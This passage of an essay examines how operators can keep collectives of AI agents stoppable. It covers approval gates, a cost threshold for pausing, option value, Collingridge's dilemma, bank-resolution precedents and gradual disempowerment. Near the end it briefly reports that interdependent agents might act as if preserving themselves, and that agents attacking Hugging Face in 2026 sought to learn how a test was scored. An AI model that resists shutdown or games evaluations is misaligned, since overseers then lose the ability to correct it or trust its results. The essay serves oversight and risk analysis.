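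A delay lets people cancel only the most recent mistakes. Suppose a group of agents sends 600 messages an hour, and each message is held for ten minutes before it goes out. If a fault affects every message and someone notices after half an hour, the agents have written 300 faulty messages. The last 100 can still be deleted, but the other 200 have already been sent. Delays also add up when agents work in sequence. If six agents each wait ten minutes before passing on their results, the task takes an extra hour.

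Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting agents take compensable actions without asking, as long as the cost fits a budget that a person has already approved. A budget doesn't prevent harmful disclosures, because emailing a list of salaries to the wrong person is free. Backups can't undo a disclosure either, and they also need protection from the agent, since one deletion at PocketOS erased both the company's data and its backups.

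A gate can also do more than allow or refuse an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six other responses: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's powers, modify the action, defer it, or roll it back. If an agent wants to email a new contract to 40 clients, the gate could hold the emails until a manager arrives in the morning. In Tallam's prototype, the automated decision took a few millionths of a second, so nearly all the delay would come from waiting for people. Tallam has not yet tested the complete system with working agents.

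These methods work better together. Zhai and colleagues recommend leaving irreversible steps until late in a task. On the trip to Germany, if the agent had reserved all five items before paying for any, it would have found the return flight full while it could still drop the other four at no charge. The traveller could also have approved one complete itinerary instead of five separate payments. A single approval saves attention only if the traveller checks the whole itinerary carefully, and the reservations have to last until the traveller replies. If the airline holds a seat for 20 minutes and the traveller is in an hour-long meeting, the agent has to start again.

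## When should a collective be stopped, and can stopping become too costly?

Reservations, delays and approvals make mistakes easier to undo, but an operator will still sometimes suspect, without being sure, that agents are going wrong. The operator must then choose between pausing them, which wastes useful work if nothing is wrong, and letting them run while somebody checks, which leaves more to repair if something is.

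### A rule for pausing

Suppose the check takes an hour, and the operator has to decide whether the agents keep working in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability that they are making a mistake, *S* the cost of a needless pause, and *G* the amount that another hour of mistaken action would add to the reversal cost. Pausing risks an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*S*, and carrying on risks *pG*. Pausing is therefore cheaper when

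*p* > *S*/(*S* + *G*)

If an hour's pause costs a wholesaler $10,000 in late orders, the threshold depends on *G* as follows:

| Added reversal cost (*G*) | Pause if the probability of a mistake exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% |
| $40,000 | 20% |
| $90,000 | 10% |
| $490,000 | 2% |

An operator who sees a 5% chance of a mistake should let the agents run if *G* is $40,000 but stop them if it is $490,000. When agents build on one another's actions, *G* rises the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, so weaker evidence justifies a pause.

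The rule assumes that a pause stops all the harm, but a hotel deadline can still pass while the agents are idle. It also assumes that agents don't rush to act when they expect a pause. If the check takes four hours, *S* and *G* should both cover four hours, and in a growing cascade *G* will be more than four times as large. The rule also treats a loss of $490,000 as exactly 49 times as bad as a loss of $10,000. A company should pause sooner if the larger loss would bankrupt it.

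At a threshold of 2%, most pauses will be false alarms. If the operator always pauses at exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 pauses will be needless. Those 49 pauses cost $490,000 in total, the same amount the fiftieth saves.

Even when a fairly accurate alarm sounds, the chance of a real mistake may be below the 2% needed to justify a pause. Suppose agents make a mistake in one hour out of every 1,000, and an alarm sounds in 90% of those hours and in 5% of the others. Over 1,000 hours, it will average about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so the chance of a mistake when it sounds is 1.8%. Pausing every time would cost about $500,000 and save about $441,000.

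The operator could wait for a second warning. If another check has the same error rates as the alarm, and its errors are unrelated to the alarm's, the chance that there is a real mistake rises to about 24% after both give a warning. The second check will miss a tenth of the real mistakes that the alarm caught. If it takes five minutes, the expected cost of the delay is only about $700.

False alarms can also change *S* and *p*. Customers may leave a supplier that keeps stopping, which makes each pause more expensive. Staff may ignore the warnings, as staff at Knight Capital did.

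### Keeping options open

A pause is useful partly because the operator can end it at any time, whereas nobody may be able to reverse what the agents would have done. Economists worked out the value of this kind of waiting while studying whether to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by Claude Henry the same year showed that people who expect to learn more should be more cautious about an irreversible step than average costs and benefits suggest. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying such a step.

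Suppose a city can hand its bus scheduling to AI agents and close its control room. Once the controllers have left, the city can't get them back. The change would save £2 million in the first year. After that, it has a 60% chance of working well and bringing another £10 million, and a 40% chance of working badly and costing £10 million. By the end of the first year, the city will know from other cities' experience which of these to expect.

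| Choice | First year | Later years, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now | £2 million | £2 million | £4 million |
| Wait a year, then switch only if the news is good | Nothing | £6 million | £6 million |
| Use the agents now, but keep the control room for a year at a cost of £1 million | £1 million | £6 million | £7 million |

The city's expected gain is £2 million higher if it waits, although switching now would still gain it an expected £4 million. Waiting gives up £2 million of savings but avoids a 40% chance of losing £10 million, which is an expected loss of £4 million.

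Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). They argued that a company that can postpone an investment should want more than a small expected profit before committing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, asked how their idea related to the earlier one, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the exact relation. In the bus example, the £4 million the city gains from learning is the quasi-option value, and the £2 million left after subtracting the lost savings is Dixit and Pindyck's option value.

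Waiting is worth this much only if the city learns about the agents while it waits. If it could learn only by using them, it would be just as uncertain a year later and would have lost £2 million. The best choice in the table is to use the agents while keeping the controllers, because the city then learns, saves money and can still go back.

### When delay is itself irreversible

The argument for waiting assumes that only acting is irreversible. The OECD points out that spending on specialised equipment, such as a fishing fleet, can be irreversible too. A government that buys special equipment to protect a forest can't get its money back if the threat turns out to be small.

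A pause can also destroy things. If agents match donated kidneys to patients, a long enough pause will spoil a kidney, but a wrong match may waste one and harm the patient as well. The pause rule still applies, but *S* now includes a life that the kidney might have saved, so the threshold for pausing is much higher than for late orders.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. If the target had been a missile, holding fire could also have led to deaths. The power to stop a system is of limited use to people who have a minute to decide and no better information than the system has.

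Some writers apply this argument to technology as a whole. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, for instance, argues that failing to innovate is irresponsible too. This is persuasive when delay harms people, as with a late vaccine, but less so when it only postpones a profit. In the bus example, the city should switch at once only if the first year's savings exceed £4 million.

### Collingridge's dilemma

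Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life but can't yet foresee its effects on society. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects become visible only as companies build products, expand them and make them part of economic and social life, and that each of those steps also makes the technology harder to withdraw.

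For a collective of agents, this means *p* is hardest to judge when a pause causes little disruption. After a week's trial, nobody has much evidence about how the agents behave in an emergency, but switching them off inconveniences few people. After five years, the evidence is much better, but hundreds of firms may have arranged their work around the agents.

Collingridge recommended technologies that people can correct easily once they discover a mistake, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A city that followed this advice might buy agents from two suppliers on short contracts, even if one long contract were cheaper.

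Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. They also find the idea of "control" problematic. No single actor makes decisions for a whole society, and the companies that profit from a technology have more say over it than most of the people it affects.

The history of leaded petrol suggests that both halves of the dilemma can be too pessimistic. Health experts warned in the 1920s that the lead would poison people, so the harm was foreseeable when few cars depended on it. Leaded petrol stayed on sale more because of manufacturers' interests than because of ignorance. Governments eventually removed it even though most of the world's cars had been using it, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. This late change was possible because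 refiners had other ways to make suitable fuel. But it took most of a century, and children already harmed by the lead did not recover.

### When others depend on the collective

Suppose the wholesaler's agents start ordering medicines for hospitals. At first every hospital has a pharmacist who can order by telephone, so pausing the agents for an hour still costs only $10,000. Then the hospitals cut those posts, and an hour's pause costs $300,000 in cancelled operations.

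The hospitals lose their deliveries during a pause whether or not the agents are making a mistake. The operator therefore has to subtract *S* from what a justified pause saves. If *H* is the whole amount that an hour of mistaken action adds to the reversal cost, then *G* = *H* − *S*, and the rule becomes

*p* > *S*/*H*

With *H* at $500,000, the threshold is 2% when a pause costs $10,000, as before, and 60% when a pause costs $300,000. If a pause costs $600,000, no level of suspicion justifies pausing the agents to check.

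The threshold rises when customers lose their alternatives, because *S* then grows faster than *H*. Adding customers doesn't raise it by itself. If ten times as many hospitals join, *S* and *H* may both rise tenfold, leaving the threshold the same.

Once the check has confirmed a mistake, the decision changes, because the mistake will continue until somebody fixes it. Suppose the repair requires a six-hour stop at $600,000 an hour, or $3.6 million in total. A mistake that adds $500,000 in costs every hour will exceed that total in under eight hours, so stopping is clearly worthwhile, even though it was too expensive an hour earlier.

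If nobody can repair or replace the agents, however, stopping them costs $600,000 an hour indefinitely. The hospitals would be right to tolerate the mistake, which costs $500,000 an hour. A collective therefore becomes too costly to stop permanently when its customers have no repair or substitute, but they can develop either one while the agents keep running.

An operator may also tolerate a mistake because other people pay for it. If the operator bears the full $10,000 cost of a needless pause but only a tenth of a $490,000 reversal cost, its threshold for pausing is 17% instead of 2%. Making the operator liable for the rest of the reversal cost would return the threshold to 2%.

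Investors can also depend on an AI company. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025) reported that OpenAI had become so central to the AI economy that its troubles could put other companies and investors at significant risk. This financial dependence differs from a hospital's dependence on a system, because a bankrupt company's software can keep running under a new owner, while a hospital may have to do without a faulty system even if the system's owner is rich.

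Companies also have a reason to encourage dependence. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht compares OpenAI with the East India Company, which the British government rescued in the 1770s with subsidies and protective laws because it couldn't let the company collapse. But Leicht warns that AI developers who exaggerate how indispensable they are could turn people against policies that favour AI.

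### What happened when governments planned for bank failures

Banks offer the best-tested precedent, because governments have repeatedly judged them too costly to stop. In September 2008 the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. Markets reacted so badly that the government rescued AIG, a large insurer, the next day. Governments then required the largest banks to prepare for "resolution", in which officials take over a failing bank and keep its essential services running while shareholders and lenders bear the losses.

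The Financial Stability Board (2021), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that these reforms had made banks safer and reduced the temptation to rely on a rescue. But few banks had gone through resolution by then, so it had only indirect evidence of how well resolution worked.

Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, was a much harder test. Its customers withdrew up to 15 billion francs a day in October 2022, and the withdrawals resumed in March 2023. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes a resolution that officials had prepared over several months and could have carried out on Sunday 19 March. They would have cancelled the bank's shares, converted more than 50 billion francs of its debt into new shares, and replaced its managers. The bank would have reopened on Monday with ample capital.

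Instead, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to take over Credit Suisse. They feared a resolution would frighten markets already shaken by American bank failures, and doubted it would restore confidence in Credit Suisse. The government overrode the shareholders' right to vote on the merger and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS covered the first 5 billion. The central bank offered new loans of up to 200 billion francs.

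Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds lost their whole investment in them. In a resolution, the shareholders would have received nothing. Taxpayers took a large risk but suffered no lasting loss, because by August 2023 Credit Suisse had repaid its government-backed loans, and that month UBS gave up the government guarantee.

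The Financial Stability Board, which designed the framework, concluded that it was sound because it had given the Swiss authorities an alternative they could have used. That conclusion is generous, because the preparation gave officials a fallback if the merger talks failed but not enough confidence to choose resolution in a crisis, and nobody knows whether resolution would have worked. Most people interviewed by a Swiss expert group thought the danger of a global financial crisis was considerably less serious than the Swiss authorities did.

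Resolution went further in the United States that spring, when officials took over three failing banks without rescuing their shareholders or unsecured lenders. At two of them, including Silicon Valley Bank, officials protected even deposits above the insured limit, to stop the panic from spreading. Silicon Valley Bank had lost more than $40 billion of deposits in a day, and customers were about to withdraw another $100 billion. It wasn't on the international list of systemically important banks and had only recently become subject to resolution planning. Officials worried less about its size than about how closely other banks resembled it. A regulator that watches only the largest AI collectives could similarly overlook the risk from smaller ones, especially if many of them use the same model.

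The Credit Suisse rescue also left Switzerland more dependent on UBS, and more than three years later parliament was still deciding how to make another rescue less likely. In September 2026 the upper house voted to make UBS back its foreign subsidiaries with 90% core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first (Siegert, 2026, *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS*). A committee of the lower house supported the same figure in November, according to *Lex UBS (2026)*.

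Unlike a bank's resolution plan, a plan for AI agents would have to give customers a replacement, either a different system that can take over or people who can still do the work. Officials can cancel a bank's debts over a weekend and let the same staff and computers handle payments on Monday, because the staff and computers didn't cause the failure. But if a collective of agents is making harmful decisions, keeping it running would continue the harm.

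### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem of dependence to all of society. It argues that people could permanently lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. Companies, officials and individuals would each hand a little more work over to AI for good reasons, until people could neither direct these institutions nor do without the AI systems running them. At worst, people might be unable to obtain food or land. This outcome depends on several steps, some better supported by evidence than others.

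**Competition has to keep pushing people to delegate.** A company that insists on human approval may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. The best evidence comes from finance, where competition has led firms to use trading programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, as Hammond and colleagues note. A public hospital is under less pressure. Old equipment and procedures can also slow adoption for decades. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and didn't pass half until around 1919, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems, but AI agents may be adopted faster because they don't require a company to rebuild its factory.

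**Stopping becomes too costly only if people lose the ability to take back the work they gave to AI.** Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in human skills once they think AI will replace them, even before it can. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some early evidence that skills fade. They studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterward. Other changes over those months may have contributed to the drop, and the doctors could still do the examination.

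The loss could also be hard to see from inside one organisation. Suppose ten hospitals each plan to borrow a neighbour's pharmacists if their ordering agents fail. Any one of them can safely cut its own pharmacists, but if all ten do so, none will have anyone to borrow, even though each made a sensible decision on the facts it had.

**Institutions have less reason to serve people they no longer need.** Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence does much to keep institutions serving human interests, and compare a future AI economy to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) weakens that comparison, because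 it followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Pensioners also get a great deal from governments without working, because they vote. But even oil states need human police and soldiers, so there is no historical example of a government that needs hardly anybody.

**For a collective to become too hard to stop, healthy institutions must fail to correct the others.** A government could tax AI companies and share the money out, but citizens would then depend on the government for their income, and the government would depend less on them. Companies could also use their wealth to influence policy, as tobacco companies did for decades. Governments still eventually taxed and restricted smoking, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to below 12%. Regulation worked late against a rich industry, and it would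 be harder against one that also administered taxes.

**The loss has to be permanent.** This step has the least evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could help a state predict and suppress protest, removing people's last means of resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe pressures that reinforce one another but leave out those that would slow or reverse the process. People organise, go to court, refuse to use products and elect new governments, and countries adopt technology at different speeds. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the most capable systems arrive. That is a good reason to doubt that people would become helpless smoothly, but conflict can also leave them worse off, so it doesn't guarantee that they would regain control.

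People might also deliberately give up the power to stop. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to guarantee a nuclear response if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. Such a threat deters an enemy better if nobody can call it off, but that also makes a false alarm far more dangerous. They add that a group of AI agents that rely on one another might act as if it wanted to preserve itself, even if no single agent did. They describe emergent goals as a speculative subject, and in early 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did work toward a shared goal, but it was mainly to learn how a test was scored.

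### Would competition, substitutes or regulation help?

Competition among AI suppliers lets customers switch when a collective is faulty. If a hospital can move to another supplier within a day, stopping the collective disrupts its work for at most a day. But competition only makes it easier to leave one supplier, not to stop using AI altogether. Switching also doesn't help if the suppliers all use the same underlying model and make the same mistake. And competition among suppliers can increase the pressure to remove human checks, since the checks cost money.

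Regulation can reduce that pressure by imposing the same cost on everyone. A hospital that keeps two pharmacists who can order by hand, at $200,000 a year, looks inefficient if it is the only one, but it is at no disadvantage if the law requires every hospital to do the same. Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting the kinds of commitment that AI agents may make and keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, though they warn that people often defer to automated advice. International competition is harder to deal with because a government can't impose its rules on a rival state.

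*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* describes one route to disempowerment, in which capable AI spreads widely, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford necessities. It concludes that much of the response would have to come after deployment, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Collingridge expected control to be most difficult at that stage, so the response would work better if people had kept some alternatives from the start.

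Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. This would show how much people had delegated, but not how hard it would be to take the work back. A hospital could measure that difficulty directly by switching off its ordering agents for a few hours each quarter, at a quiet time, and having staff order by hand. If the test costs $10,000, the hospital can still afford to pause the agents in an emergency. If it costs $300,000, the hospital learns how expensive a pause is while the agents are working properly and can be switched back on.
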